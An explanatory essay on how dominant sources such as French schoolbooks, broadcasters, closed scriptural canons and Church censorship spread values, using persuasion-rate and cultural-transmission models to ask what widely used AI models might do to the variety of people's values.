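# How Canons, Mass Schooling and Broadcast Monopolies Spread One Source's Values, and What They Suggest about Widely Used AI Models

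## What does it mean for one source to spread its values across a society?

Single-source dominance means that one text, institution or outlet supplies most of what a population hears on questions of value, such as what a citizen owes to the country. Scriptures, school curricula, reference works and broadcasters have all held that position. A child in a French village school of the 1880s, for example, very likely learned to read from *Le Tour de la France par deux enfants*, which Augustine Fouillée published in 1877 under the pen name G. Bruno. In the story, two orphan brothers leave Alsace-Lorraine after Prussia takes it and travel through France, learning its geography and history. The book sold three million copies in its first ten years and seven million by 1914, according to Maillard (2019), in *Rewriting the Nation*, and most children who went through French primary schools between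 1880 and 1945 studied it. By Maillard's count, the word "France" occurs 146 times in the first edition and "patrie" (fatherland) 65 times.

Researchers now ask a similar question about conversational AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies supply these models to very large numbers of people, and the models' answers tend to favour some values over others. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) put 116 short moral scenarios to leading models. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, most of the models favoured care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity, though models from different companies also differed. In the Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They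 warned of value lock-in, in which one set of values stays dominant indefinitely because the forces that would change it have gone. Their warning rests on equations and simulations because nobody has yet observed such a society, whereas the older cases have outcomes that can be studied.

### Reach, belief, behaviour and variety

The claim that a schoolbook spread its values can mean at least four things, and writers often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

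Reach is the share of a population that receives the source. The sales of Fouillée's book are good evidence of its reach, but they do not show how much of a child's information came from it (its attention share, which matters for whether values converge) or how children interpreted it. *Forger l'identité citoyenne* (Fillion-Quibel, 2025) compares five editions from 1877 to 1905 and traces how the story presents republican values; for instance, it pairs liberty with duty to the fatherland. The article concludes that the book helped bring young people into the national community. That may well be right, but analyzing the text can only establish what pupils read, not the book's attention share or how pupils interpreted it.

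A source changes belief when people come to hold a view that they would not have held without it. It changes behaviour when they do something they would not otherwise have done, such as voting for a party or reporting for military service. Belief and behaviour often change together, but either can change without the other. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence, describes an experiment from the 1920s in which a researcher named Gosnell gave 3,000 Chicago voters a card reminding them to register and gave 2,700 others nothing. Registration was 42 percent among those with the card and 33 percent among those without, though presumably hardly anyone's political opinions changed. The same survey describes two studies from the 1940s and 1950s that followed American voters through presidential campaigns. After months of political messages, most of these voters were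 more convinced of the views they had started with, but very few switched parties, so a count of votes would not have shown the change in their beliefs.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of values within a population. AI researchers sometimes use the word more loosely. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), "value homogenization" covers the worry that language models reinforce dominant norms and push other value systems to the margins. That wording runs together a shift of the average and a loss of variety, and either can happen without the other. Suppose that five people each give a score from 0 to 10 for how much a citizen owes to the nation (the figures are invented):

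| | The five scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Everyone moves up two points | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7 | 2.0 |
| The outer scores move toward the middle | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.6 |

The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. When everyone moves up two points, the source has persuaded the whole group, but its members disagree as much as before. When the outer scores move inward, four of the five people have changed their minds and most of the disagreement has gone, but the average stays the same, so a poll that reported only the average would show no effect.

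An experiment has also found that the average of people's values and the variety among them can change separately. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a fourth read a fixed text written by AI models. After that dilemma, the average priorities of the three groups that talked to an AI had shifted from social toward personal concerns, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the readers, and Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the shift in the average had largely faded, but the spread of values had narrowed relative to the readers. Participants in those groups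 had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though they had not detectably moved toward the same ranking.

The finding about variety warrants more caution than the finding about averages. With fifty people per group, an average can be estimated much more precisely than a spread, and part of the gap arose because the readers had become more varied. Still, measuring only the average, or measuring only once, would have led to a different conclusion.

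### Why influence is hard to measure

The obvious test of a source's influence is to compare people who were exposed to it with people who were not, but the two groups usually differed beforehand.

Maillard discusses maps of France that the historian Eugen Weber compiled from military records of 1814 to 1879, showing where local people were indifferent to the army, hostile to troops or keen to avoid service. These unpatriotic districts match almost perfectly the districts where few people could read. The less literate districts were also more rural and more isolated, and in some of them, such as Breton-speaking Brittany, few people spoke French. Isolation alone could have limited both schooling and attachment to France, so the match does not show that schooling made people patriotic.

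People also choose what they read and where they send their children. In 1882 and 1883 Catholic clergy urged parents to withdraw their children from schools that used new civics textbooks Rome had condemned as hostile to religion. Where parents obeyed, the remaining pupils would have come more often from homes that already found the lessons acceptable. A later comparison of those pupils with pupils of Catholic schools would reflect differences between their homes as well as the effect of the books.

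And states tend to teach what many people already believe. The laws named after the minister Jules Ferry made French primary schooling free in 1881, then compulsory and secular in 1882, but two thirds of the deputies in the national chamber were already republicans by 1876. Maillard cites the historians François Furet and Jacques Ozouf, who estimate that the vast majority of French children attended some kind of school by the end of the 1870s, and who regard the Ferry laws as a consequence of widespread literacy, not its cause. So if the adults of 1900 were literate republicans, a large part of them would have been so under any curriculum, and we can't tell from the comparison how large that part was.

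A natural experiment, in which chance exposes some people to a source and not others, avoids this problem. For example, a hill may block a radio signal from one valley but not the next. The residents do not choose whether the signal reaches them, so if the valleys are otherwise alike, a difference in their later behaviour is a fair estimate of the broadcasts' effect.

The standard modern case is the arrival of the American channel Fox News. People who watch Fox News differ politically from people who do not, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the channel's effect. But between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added the channel in some towns and not others. DellaVigna and a co-author, Ethan Kaplan, found that which towns got it was largely haphazard, once they had accounted for a set of known differences between towns. They therefore compared the votes of whole towns with and without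 access to the channel, because residents chose whether to watch it but not whether it was available.

This method is hard to apply to dominant sources because it requires a comparison group that the source did not reach. The more dominant the source, the smaller that group is, and when everyone hears the same broadcaster, there is no one left to compare. The best measurements therefore tend to come from years when a source was still spreading or from places it had not reached.

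### The persuasion rate

Even good natural experiments are hard to compare with one another. A channel that half a town watches will move more votes than a leaflet that one household in ten receives, though the leaflet may be the more convincing of the two. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, the published version of their survey, put the results of many studies on one scale, the persuasion rate: the percentage of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who receive it and were not already persuaded. The formula is

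f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

and multiplying by 100 turns f into a percentage. T (for treatment) marks the group with more exposure to the message, and C (for control) marks the comparison group.

- yT and yC are the shares of the two groups that show the behaviour, for instance the shares that vote for a party.
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that receive the message.
- y0 is the share that would show the behaviour if there were no message at all.

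The formula follows from a simple model of persuasion. In any group, a share y0 would have voted for the party without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, a share e hears the message, and it persuades a fraction f of those who hear it. Support in the group is therefore y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes the first term and leaves yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0), which rearranges into the formula.

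Suppose a radio station backs a party. In one region 50 percent of people hear it, but in another, behind a ridge of hills, only 10 percent do. The party wins 44.5 percent of the vote in the first region and 40.9 percent in the second. Without the station, it would have won 40 percent in both. The regions differ by 3.6 points in votes and 40 points in exposure, and 0.036/0.40 is 0.09. Since 60 percent of people would not have voted for the party without the station, f is 0.09/0.60, or 15 percent.

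In practice nobody observes the 40 percent, so researchers often use yC instead, which here would give 15.2 percent. The error is small if few people in the comparison group hear the message or if the message has little effect.

A small change in behaviour can result from a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the target group received it, and 80 percent of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. It matters more for a whole society that a source can reach everyone, with a respectable persuasion rate, and still not win over a majority. If everyone heard the invented station and it stayed equally persuasive, the party's share would rise only from 40 to 49 percent.

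DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that the persuasion rate is an average that depends on the quality of the message and on what the audience believed beforehand. Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the effect of persuasion* that f need not be the persuasion rate of any actual population. The formula assumes that the message reaches supporters and opponents alike and is equally convincing to everyone. Suppose instead that 60 percent of a town already back the party and that one person in ten listens to the station. Suppose also that none of the listeners backed the party beforehand and that the station convinces them all. Support rises by ten points relative to a town without the station, and the formula gives 0.10/0.10 × 1/0.40, which is 250 percent.

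Jun and Lee recommend claiming only a minimum. If the message never drives anyone away, the rate for the whole population is at least (yT − yC)/(1 − yC), which is about 6 percent for the invented station. That condition doesn't always hold, because attempts to impose a belief sometimes provoke a movement against it. When Jun and Lee applied their method to the original Fox News data, they could place the population's average rate only between 1 and 99 percent.

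The persuasion rate also doesn't measure how varied opinion is. When 40 percent of people support the party, two people picked at random disagree about it 48 percent of the time. When the invented station raises support to 44.5 percent, they disagree 49.4 percent of the time, because the population is closer to an even split. The station has therefore made opinion slightly less uniform by persuading people. Had support started at 80 percent, the same persuasion rate would have reduced disagreement. A high persuasion rate alone therefore doesn't show that opinion has become more uniform, since that also depends on where opinion started.

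The formula also leaves out time. The studies that DellaVigna and Gentzkow tabulate measure behaviour over very different periods: on the spot for a fund-raiser at the door, a few days for a reminder to vote, and ten years for the arrival of television in American counties. A rate of 15 percent could describe people who changed their minds for life or people who changed them back within a year. For a school that hopes to form adults, whether the change lasts is most of what matters.

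The formula's other large omission is sincerity. DellaVigna and Gentzkow concentrate on what people do, and their 2009 working paper explicitly sets aside research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes. This works well for election turnout, since official records of who voted are more reliable than people's own reports. It works poorly in a classroom, or under a government that punishes dissent, because a pupil who recites the lesson to avoid trouble looks the same as one who believes it. Public agreement without private belief is called preference falsification, and the formula cannot distinguish it from sincere agreement. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also restrict persuasion to messages, excluding payment and outright coercion, but the major historical sources seldom relied on messages alone. French schools pressed children to give up their regional languages and made many of them ashamed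 to speak them, as Maillard describes, while the schoolbook praised the diversity of the provinces. A persuasion rate for such a school would count both the children whom the book convinced and those who had learned to keep quiet.

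## Why would one source make people's values converge, and what holds them apart?

Children learn values from their parents, from other children, and from adults outside the family such as teachers and priests. In the 1970s the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman began to model mathematically how much it matters who does the teaching. Anthropologists still use their terms, as Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024) do in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*. Transmission is vertical from parent to child, horizontal between members of the same generation, and oblique from adults other than the parents. One-to-many transmission is the extreme case of oblique transmission, in which one teacher, text or outlet passes a belief to many people.

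Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's first models showed that the variety of a trait depends on the balance between vertical transmission (from parents) and oblique transmission (from other adults of the parents' generation), according to the review *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (2024). When parents do the teaching, each family hands on its own version, so variety survives and the society changes slowly. In one-to-many transmission, everyone copies the same teacher, and a change in the teacher's views reaches a whole generation at once. The population should therefore change fast and keep little variety.

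Parents and children resemble each other in their values. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 203 undergraduates and both their parents. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026) reports that parents' and children's answers correlated at up to 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics, where 1 would be a perfect match. But families also share genes and a church, so parental teaching may not explain all of the resemblance.

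*Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) tests the prediction about one-to-many transmission with a mathematical model of a band of 25 people, in which newborns replace the dead one at a time. In one version, each newborn copies a random member of the band. In another, every newborn copies the same teacher until that teacher dies. Someone then invents a new custom that is no better or worse than the old one.

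| Who the newborns copy | Who invents the custom | Chance that the whole band adopts it | Average time to full adoption, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Anyone | 4% | 24 generations |
| The teacher | The teacher | 52% | 4.1 generations |
| The teacher | Someone else | 2% | 5.1 generations |

The band with a teacher was also highly uniform, as Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's reasoning implies, but in the long run it changed no faster than the band without one. If everyone invents one custom, the band without a teacher adopts 25 × 0.04 = 1 of them on average. The band with a teacher adopts 0.52 of the teacher's and 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 of everyone else's, also 1 in total. The teacher's customs are far more likely to spread, and everyone else's are less likely to. A teacher who invents twice as often as other people raises the total to 1.52, and one who never invents lowers it to 0.48.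 A source with a fixed message, such as a canon, should therefore slow change. Aoki and colleagues had Stone Age toolmakers in mind and advise using their figures only for comparison.

### Moving part of the way

In that model people adopt a custom completely or not at all. Values often move by degrees, and a simple averaging model describes this better. It belongs to a tradition that goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 studied how a group can reach agreement by repeatedly averaging its members' opinions. Here everyone listens to one source whose message never changes. If x is a person's opinion, s is the source's position and w is the fraction of the remaining distance that the person moves in each period, then

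x(next) = (1 − w)x + ws

With w = 0.05, 95 percent of the gap between person and source remains after one period, and about 90 percent after two. The gap halves in ln 0.5/ln 0.95, or about 13.5 periods, and less than one percent remains after 100. With a weaker source, w = 0.01, the gap takes 69 periods to halve. Any w above zero eventually brings full agreement, so in this model the strength of the influence affects only how long agreement takes.

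As the listeners move toward the source, they also move toward one another. Subtracting one person's equation from another's cancels the source, so the gap between the two people shrinks by the same 5 percent per period. With the five invented scores from the previous section (2, 4, 5, 6 and 8) and a source at 10, the average rises from 5 to 7.5 and the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.0 after 13.5 periods.

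Now add a rival source at 0 and give it a weight of 0.01. Opinion stops moving when the two pulls cancel:

x(final) = (0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 0)/(0.05 + 0.01) = 8.33

Everyone settles five sixths of the way from the rival to the first source, however long the process runs. The rival also makes listeners agree with each other slightly sooner, because the gap between any two of them now shrinks by 6 percent per period instead of 5. But rival sources keep a society varied if different people listen to different ones. For example, someone who gave the rival a weight of 0.05 and the first source 0.01 would settle at 1.67.

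The model assumes that everyone hears the source, that no one reacts against it, and that people take its message as seriously when it is far from their own view as when it is close. It also assumes that nothing else affects their opinions. If each person's opinion also shifts slightly at random every period, because of a bereavement or a new job, say, variety never disappears. The standard deviation of opinions levels off at about 7.1 times the size of a typical random shift with w = 0.01 and about 3.2 times with w = 0.05, so five times the influence reduces the lasting variety by only a little more than half.

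### Attention shares and the power of a media owner

Where people settle between two sources depends on the sources' relative weight. The economist Andrea Prat uses a similar quantity, the attention share, to measure the power of media owners. If a person follows four news outlets equally, each gets a quarter of that person's attention. An outlet's attention share is the average of these fractions across the population.

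Attention share can differ sharply from reach. In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat imagines a country with two television channels that each reach half the population. The first channel's viewers use no other source, so its attention share is 50 percent. The second channel's viewers also read newspapers or websites, so its share is only 18.75 percent. An AI model that people consult alongside many other sources would likewise have a smaller attention share than reach.

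In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) asks how large an election defeat a media owner could turn into a victory. In the simplest case, a share σ of voters would choose candidate B if all reporting were honest. Outlets have many news items to choose from, and a share σ of them favour B. Each voter remembers one item and votes for the candidate it favours. An owner with attention share a wants candidate A to win, so the owner suppresses every item that favours B.

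A voter now chooses B only if the remembered item comes from another outlet, which has probability 1 − a, and also favours B, which has probability σ. So B receives (1 − a)σ of the votes and A receives 1 − (1 − a)σ. Setting A's share to one half gives the strongest opponent whom A can still match:

σ = 1/(2(1 − a))

Prat's power index is B's winning margin under honest reporting in that limiting case:

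2σ − 1 = a/(1 − a)

An owner with 20 percent of attention has a media power index of 0.25 and could overturn a defeat of 62.5 to 37.5. An owner with 50 percent has an index of 1 and can get anyone elected. News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, had an index of 0.22 in 2012. In his column *Can we measure media power?*, Prat calculates that the company could in principle reverse a defeat of 61 to 39 by shifting 11 percent of the votes.

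These figures are upper bounds because Prat chose his assumptions to favour the owner. Voters never suspect bias, and nobody switches to another outlet, although a minority of Italian viewers did switch when Silvio Berlusconi was in power. The owner doesn't care about profit or reputation, and no rival owner pushes the other way. (Memory matters too. When Prat searches for the combination of voters' memories that most helps the owner, the index for American companies roughly doubles.)

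The true figure could be far below the upper bound or fairly near it. Prat recalculated the indices using DellaVigna and Kaplan's largest estimate of how much the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share, 0.7 percentage points. That estimate implies that 91.5 percent of voters are immune to manipulation, and it lowers the indices roughly tenfold. But a later study of Fox News by Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu implies that more than 80 percent of voters are naive. That would give Fox an index of 0.154, compared with an upper bound of 0.202.

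Like the invented radio station in the previous section, an owner at the upper bound could leave voters more divided. In the News Corp example, the split goes from 61–39 to 50–50.

### Parents who push back

The voters in Prat's model and the listeners in the averaging model are passive, but the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier modelled parents who try to pass on their own values. A child whom they fail to convince copies an adult picked at random from the whole society. Majority parents put less effort into teaching because a random adult will probably share their values anyway, while minority parents teach harder as their group shrinks. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution, because teaching at home substitutes for the influence of a like-minded society.

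Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the population, and parents in each group pass on their trait at a rate equal to half the other group's share (the numbers are invented). Minority parents then succeed 40 percent of the time and majority parents 10 percent. The remaining children each copy a random adult, who has a one-in-five chance of being in the minority. As a result, 52 percent of the minority's children end up with the minority trait (40 percent plus a fifth of the other 60 percent), as do 18 percent of the majority's children (a fifth of 90 percent). In the next generation the minority's share is 0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 24.8 percent.

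The minority keeps growing until both groups teach equally hard, which here happens when each is half the population. If minority parents made only half as much effort as majority parents would in a group of the same size, the minority would settle at one third. Both groups survive in either case, so Bisin and Verdier's model predicts lasting variety where the averaging model predicts agreement. This prediction depends on parents trying harder as their group shrinks. If they tried less hard instead, the minority could die out.

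Whether a minority keeps its values also depends on whom its children meet outside the home. In Bisin and Verdier's model, some of the adults they meet belong to the minority. Suppose instead that every child whose parents fail to convince them takes the majority's values from a single school system. The minority then falls from 20 percent to 8 percent in one generation and to under 4 percent in the next, even though its parents teach harder each time. A dominant source can therefore shrink a minority that would have persisted in a more mixed society. This gives minority parents good reason to fight over the schools, as French Catholics did in 1882 and 1883. Where parents control part of a child's education, extra teaching at home may outweigh the official lesson, and economists have measured backlash against some school policies.

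### Acting alike and thinking alike

A society can look more uniform than it is if people behave alike for different reasons. *Authority matters* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2022) therefore models behaviour and attitudes separately. The authority in the model, which could be a government or a group of elders, persuades people but doesn't punish them. In each period, people choose an action by weighing material gain against the discomfort of acting against their own attitude, differing from their peers or ignoring the authority. Their attitudes then shift toward what they have just done, what their peers do and the authority's message. People differ in how strongly each influence affects them.

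One simulation models 100 bands of ten hunter-gatherers whose elders urge successful hunters to share their meat. At the start nobody shares, and most people see little reason to. When the elders' message is effective enough, a large proportion of hunters come to share, but the average attitude toward sharing usually stays below the rate of sharing, and attitudes still vary widely. If the elders then weaken their message, sharing continues for a while because people have come to value it, but it gradually disappears.

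In another simulation, an opposition leader urges citizens to protest. Strong enough propaganda produces mass protest, but only because it changes attitudes. When Gavrilets and Richerson hold attitudes fixed, hardly anyone protests at any strength of propaganda they try. They also add a government that urges people to stay at home. Together, the two rivals have the same effect as a single authority promoting a compromise weighted by their relative strength. With strengths of 0.05 and 0.01, the compromise lies five sixths of the way from the weaker side's position to the stronger side's, as in the averaging model. When the two sides are equally strong, the compromise is to protest half the time, but protests fail to take off because few people were protesting to begin with and most people follow their peers. Gavrilets and Richerson suggest that this may be why even very repressive governments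 spend heavily on persuasion.

People's attitudes tend to shift toward how they have acted, which also matters for preference falsification, where people hide their real views. In an older model by the economist Timur Kuran, private attitudes are fixed, so people who hide their discontent stay discontented and may revolt once they see others do so. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, some of those who conform outwardly come to agree, which leaves fewer people pretending and makes the existing order more stable. How many people would come to agree in a real society depends on the strength of each force, which Gavrilets and Richerson did not estimate from data. They propose doing so by recording both actions and attitudes over time, and they caution that an authority's message can backfire in related models with more complex payoffs.

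## How did closing a scriptural canon fix what could be taught?

The averaging model in the previous section assumes a source whose message never changes. Christians and Muslims tried to create such a source by closing a canon, a list or text that nobody may add to. After choosing the writings, religious authorities still had to make the copies agree, control translation, decide who could interpret the text, and bring it to people who mostly could not read.

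### Choosing the books and closing the list

In 367 Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, used his annual Easter letter to tell the churches of Egypt which books belonged to the Bible. The letter, *Of the particular books and their number*, listed twenty-two books of the Old Testament, one for each letter of the Hebrew alphabet, and the twenty-seven of the New Testament that most churches still use. He feared that simple readers would mistake other books for scripture because the titles were similar, so he ordered: "Let no man add to these, neither let him take ought from these."

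Outside the canon, Athanasius kept a second group of seven works for new converts to read, including Esther, Tobit and a book of visions called the Shepherd. He had once praised the Shepherd as "most edifying", according to *David Brakke and David M. Gwynn on Athanasius's 39th Festal Letter* (2024). He dismissed a third group, the apocrypha, as forgeries that heretics had falsely dated to make them look ancient. Christianity Today (1990) reports that some Christians had long ranked the Shepherd and the Epistle of Barnabas with the letters of the apostles, while others doubted the letters of Peter and the Book of Revelation.

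One bishop could not close the New Testament alone, although popular accounts often treat this letter as the moment it closed. Churches elsewhere in the Roman Empire, and even some in Egypt, did not accept his list in his lifetime, and general agreement took much longer. Christians never agreed on the Old Testament. Martin Luther moved Tobit, Judith and several other books to a separate section of lesser authority. In 1546 the Council of Trent, the assembly of Catholic bishops that responded to the Protestant Reformation, gave them the same rank as Genesis.

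Muslim tradition describes a much faster closure. About twenty years after Muhammad died in 632, soldiers from Syria and Iraq are said to have quarrelled over how to recite the Qur'an. The caliph Uthman then appointed a committee under Muhammad's former scribe, Zayd ibn Thabit, to write out a single text. Uthman sent copies to the main garrison towns and ordered people to burn all other versions. Ibn Mas'ud, a companion of Muhammad who taught in the Iraqi town of Kufa, reportedly refused to give up his own.

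Historians disagree about how much of this happened. In 1977 John Wansbrough argued that the Qur'an reached its final form only around two centuries after Muhammad. Few specialists now accept so late a date, because several surviving manuscripts are older. Others, such as Stephen Shoemaker, credit the caliph Abd al-Malik, who ruled from 685 to 705, with fixing the text. Marijn van Putten's work supports an earlier date. It shows that early manuscripts share the same arbitrary spellings in the same places, so scribes probably copied them all from one written original. That makes a single official text very likely, though it can't prove that Uthman commissioned it. A manuscript from Sanaa in Yemen preserves a different wording beneath its visible text, so rival versions did circulate.

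### Making the copies agree

Even a single written Qur'an allowed more than one recitation. The early Arabic script had no vowel signs and few of the dots that tell consonants apart. In the opening chapter, the same letters can be read as calling God either the "master" or the "king" of the Day of Judgement. In tenth-century Baghdad, the scholar Ibn Mujahid recognized seven readings. The authorities flogged another scholar, Ibn Shannabudh, for reciting versions that departed from Uthman's text. Later scholars accepted three more readings, bringing the number of approved readings to ten.

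Printing narrowed this variety in practice. In 1924 a committee working for the Egyptian government published an edition in Cairo that followed one of the accepted readings, Hafs. It became the model for most printed copies, although many Muslims in North and West Africa still use a different reading, Warsh. The committee relied on the scholarly literature about recitation and did not compare the oldest manuscripts, so its edition did not settle what the earliest text looked like.

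The bishops at Trent faced a similar problem with the many Latin Bibles in circulation. Their decree, reproduced in Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Council of Trent* (1995), made the Vulgate, the Latin version the Church had used for centuries, the "authentic" text for lectures, debates and sermons. Readers soon disagreed about what "authentic" meant. As Pécharman explains, the bishops may only have been naming the text that would settle disputes about doctrine, or they may have been condemning anyone who corrected the Latin from the Hebrew and Greek.

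They left translation even less settled. François (2013) finds that the debate at Trent over whether people should read the Bible in their own languages ended without a decision, in effect leaving local customs in place. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* reports that years later the pope's representative in Brussels still preferred the 1564 edition of the Church's list of forbidden books to newer ones because it let local clergy decide about such Bibles. Muslim jurists mostly treated a translation of the Qur'an as an explanation of it and required Arabic in ritual prayer. Believers who knew no Arabic could recite the text but needed a teacher to explain it.

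### Teaching and repeating it

Trent's decree also forbade anyone, "relying on his own skill", to give scripture a meaning contrary to the Church's, even in writings he never intended to publish. *Scripture and Traditions at the Council of Trent* (Minnich, 2023) describes how the bishops, at their next session, ordered lectureships on scripture to educate clergy. Better-taught priests would then preach from the Bible to everyone else.

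Much of the repetition of canonical texts happened in worship. A Muslim who performs the five daily prayers recites the opening chapter of the Qur'an at least seventeen times a day. In Catholic Europe, printing helped the popes make prayers and rites more uniform. The Antwerp printer Christophe Plantin published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. Repetition on this scale gives a text a large attention share in religious matters, even among people who own no books. But some who joined in the prayers secretly kept another faith, and many others must have understood little of the Latin or Arabic.

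### One text, opposed conclusions

The Egyptologist Jan Assmann argues that once a text is closed, its interpretation changes instead of its words. While a tradition is open, scribes can adapt a law or a story as they copy it. Once nobody may alter the words, the text becomes harder to understand and apply as language and society change. Specialists must then explain what it means for the present, and new ideas enter as commentary. Scholars in imperial China likewise wrote many commentaries on the Confucian classics. If Assmann is right, people who share a canon can come to hold very different values.

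American Christians did so over slavery. Slavery's defenders cited Leviticus, which allows the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring peoples, and the letters in which Paul tells slaves to obey their masters. Opponents cited the law in Exodus that punishes kidnapping with death, and the command to treat others as you would want to be treated. The Methodists split over slavery in 1844 and the Baptists in 1845, largely between North and South. Both sides read the same Bible, so where people lived explains far more of the disagreement than the text does.

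The teaching on lending at interest changed over time. Deuteronomy forbids charging interest to a "brother" but permits charging it to a foreigner. In 1179 a Church council barred notorious moneylenders from communion and Christian burial. In 1545 the Protestant reformer John Calvin defended moderate interest, arguing in part that the biblical law suited the circumstances of ancient Israel. By the 1830s the authorities in Rome were telling priests not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate.

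Christians also drew different conclusions from scripture about how to govern a church. Catholics based the pope's authority on Jesus's words to Peter in the Gospel of Matthew. Presbyterians pointed out that the New Testament uses "elder" and "bishop" for the same office, and they put councils of elders in charge. Congregationalists let each congregation govern itself, citing another passage in Matthew in which Jesus tells his followers to take their quarrels to "the church".

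These cases support Assmann, but the canon still limited how people could argue. A preacher who disliked a passage had to explain it away because he could not delete it. Some American abolitionists, including William Lloyd Garrison, eventually said they would reject any scripture that really supported slavery, which alienated many religious allies. So a closed canon seems to have been better at fixing which texts people had to argue from than at fixing their conclusions. To fix the conclusions too, the Church needed control over interpreters, which Trent claimed, and over what else people read.

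### The Index of Prohibited Books

Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, and the Church abolished the Index only in 1966. In the averaging model, banning rival books reduces the weight of rival sources, so opinion settles closer to the Church's position.

Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes censorship before publication, when an official examines a manuscript, from censorship afterwards, when the authorities ban a book already in circulation. The Index censored books after publication. The bishops at Trent had already ordered censorship before publication by forbidding anyone to print a book on sacred matters without the author's name and the local bishop's approval, which had to be free of charge. They extended the penalties to people who circulated unapproved manuscripts. Anyone who owned such a book and refused to name its author was to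 be treated as the author.

Enforcement depended on governments. Comino, Galasso and Graziano report in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that Venice, one of Europe's great printing centres, had very little censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed the republic's relations with the pope. Elsewhere, forbidden books circulated secretly or came from presses that the censors could not reach. The Roman archives, which opened to scholars in 1998, record many delays and conflicts among the censors.

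In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) assembled data on the books the Church censored during the Counter-Reformation, the Catholic response to Protestantism. They find that the bans still reduced the printing of forbidden authors, as the Church intended, but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. In a 2022 summary, Becker and colleagues conclude that censorship may quell dissent but "comes at the cost of losing creative minds."

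Economists who simulated the careers of Italian scholars found that banning 19 percent of non-conformist books was enough to cut the share of non-conformist authors from 51 percent in 1470–1550 to 24 percent in 1680–1750. Censorship also reduced how much the average scholar published. About half of that drop came from talented people moving into safer subjects, and the other half from missing books. These results describe what people wrote and printed, so readers' private beliefs may have changed less.

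### Marriage rules and individualism

The best-known attempt to measure the medieval Church's effect on values concerns its ban on marriage between cousins, which is not in the Bible. Leviticus lists the relatives a man may not marry, and cousins are not among them. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, had extended the ban to sixth cousins by early in the second millennium.

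*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that these rules changed how Europeans think. Where cousins marry and clans live together, people depend on their relatives and learn to value obedience and loyalty to the group. The Church also discouraged polygamy, adoption and arranged marriage, and together its rules broke clans into small households whose members had to deal with strangers. The theory predicts that people whose ancestors lived longer under the Western Church will be more individualistic, less conforming and more trusting of strangers.

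To test this, Schulz and colleagues worked out how many centuries each population had spent under the medieval Church, using the spread of bishoprics to date its arrival in different parts of Europe. They compared this exposure with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour, at three levels:

| Groups compared | Extra time under the Western Church | Difference in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
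| Countries | 500 years | 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on four of the measures |
| Regions within European countries | 1,000 years | About 0.1 standard deviations |
| Children of immigrants in the same European country | 1,000 years | 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because country averages vary much less than individuals do. The regional comparison is more convincing, since people in one country share a government and much of their history, but the effect there is small. Assuming that individualism follows a bell curve in both regions, someone from a region with an extra thousand years of exposure will be more individualistic than someone from a region without it about 53 percent of the time. All three rows describe averages rather than how much people's values vary, and a Church that made people less conforming may even have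 increased that variety.

The link between exposure to the Western Church and kinship looks much stronger. Each additional 500 years of exposure goes with a 91 percent lower rate of cousin marriage. Schulz and colleagues also found that people donate less blood in Italian provinces where cousin marriage is more common. A doubling of the rate goes with about 8 fewer bags per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28.

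But neighbouring countries often inherit both their religion and their family customs from common ancestors, so treating them as independent cases exaggerates the evidence. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, repeated the country comparison for kinship using a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry. This reduced the estimated effect of each century under the Western Church, which was to lower an index of how tightly kinship organizes a society, from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.10. Their tree is rough, and they did not retest the psychological measures.

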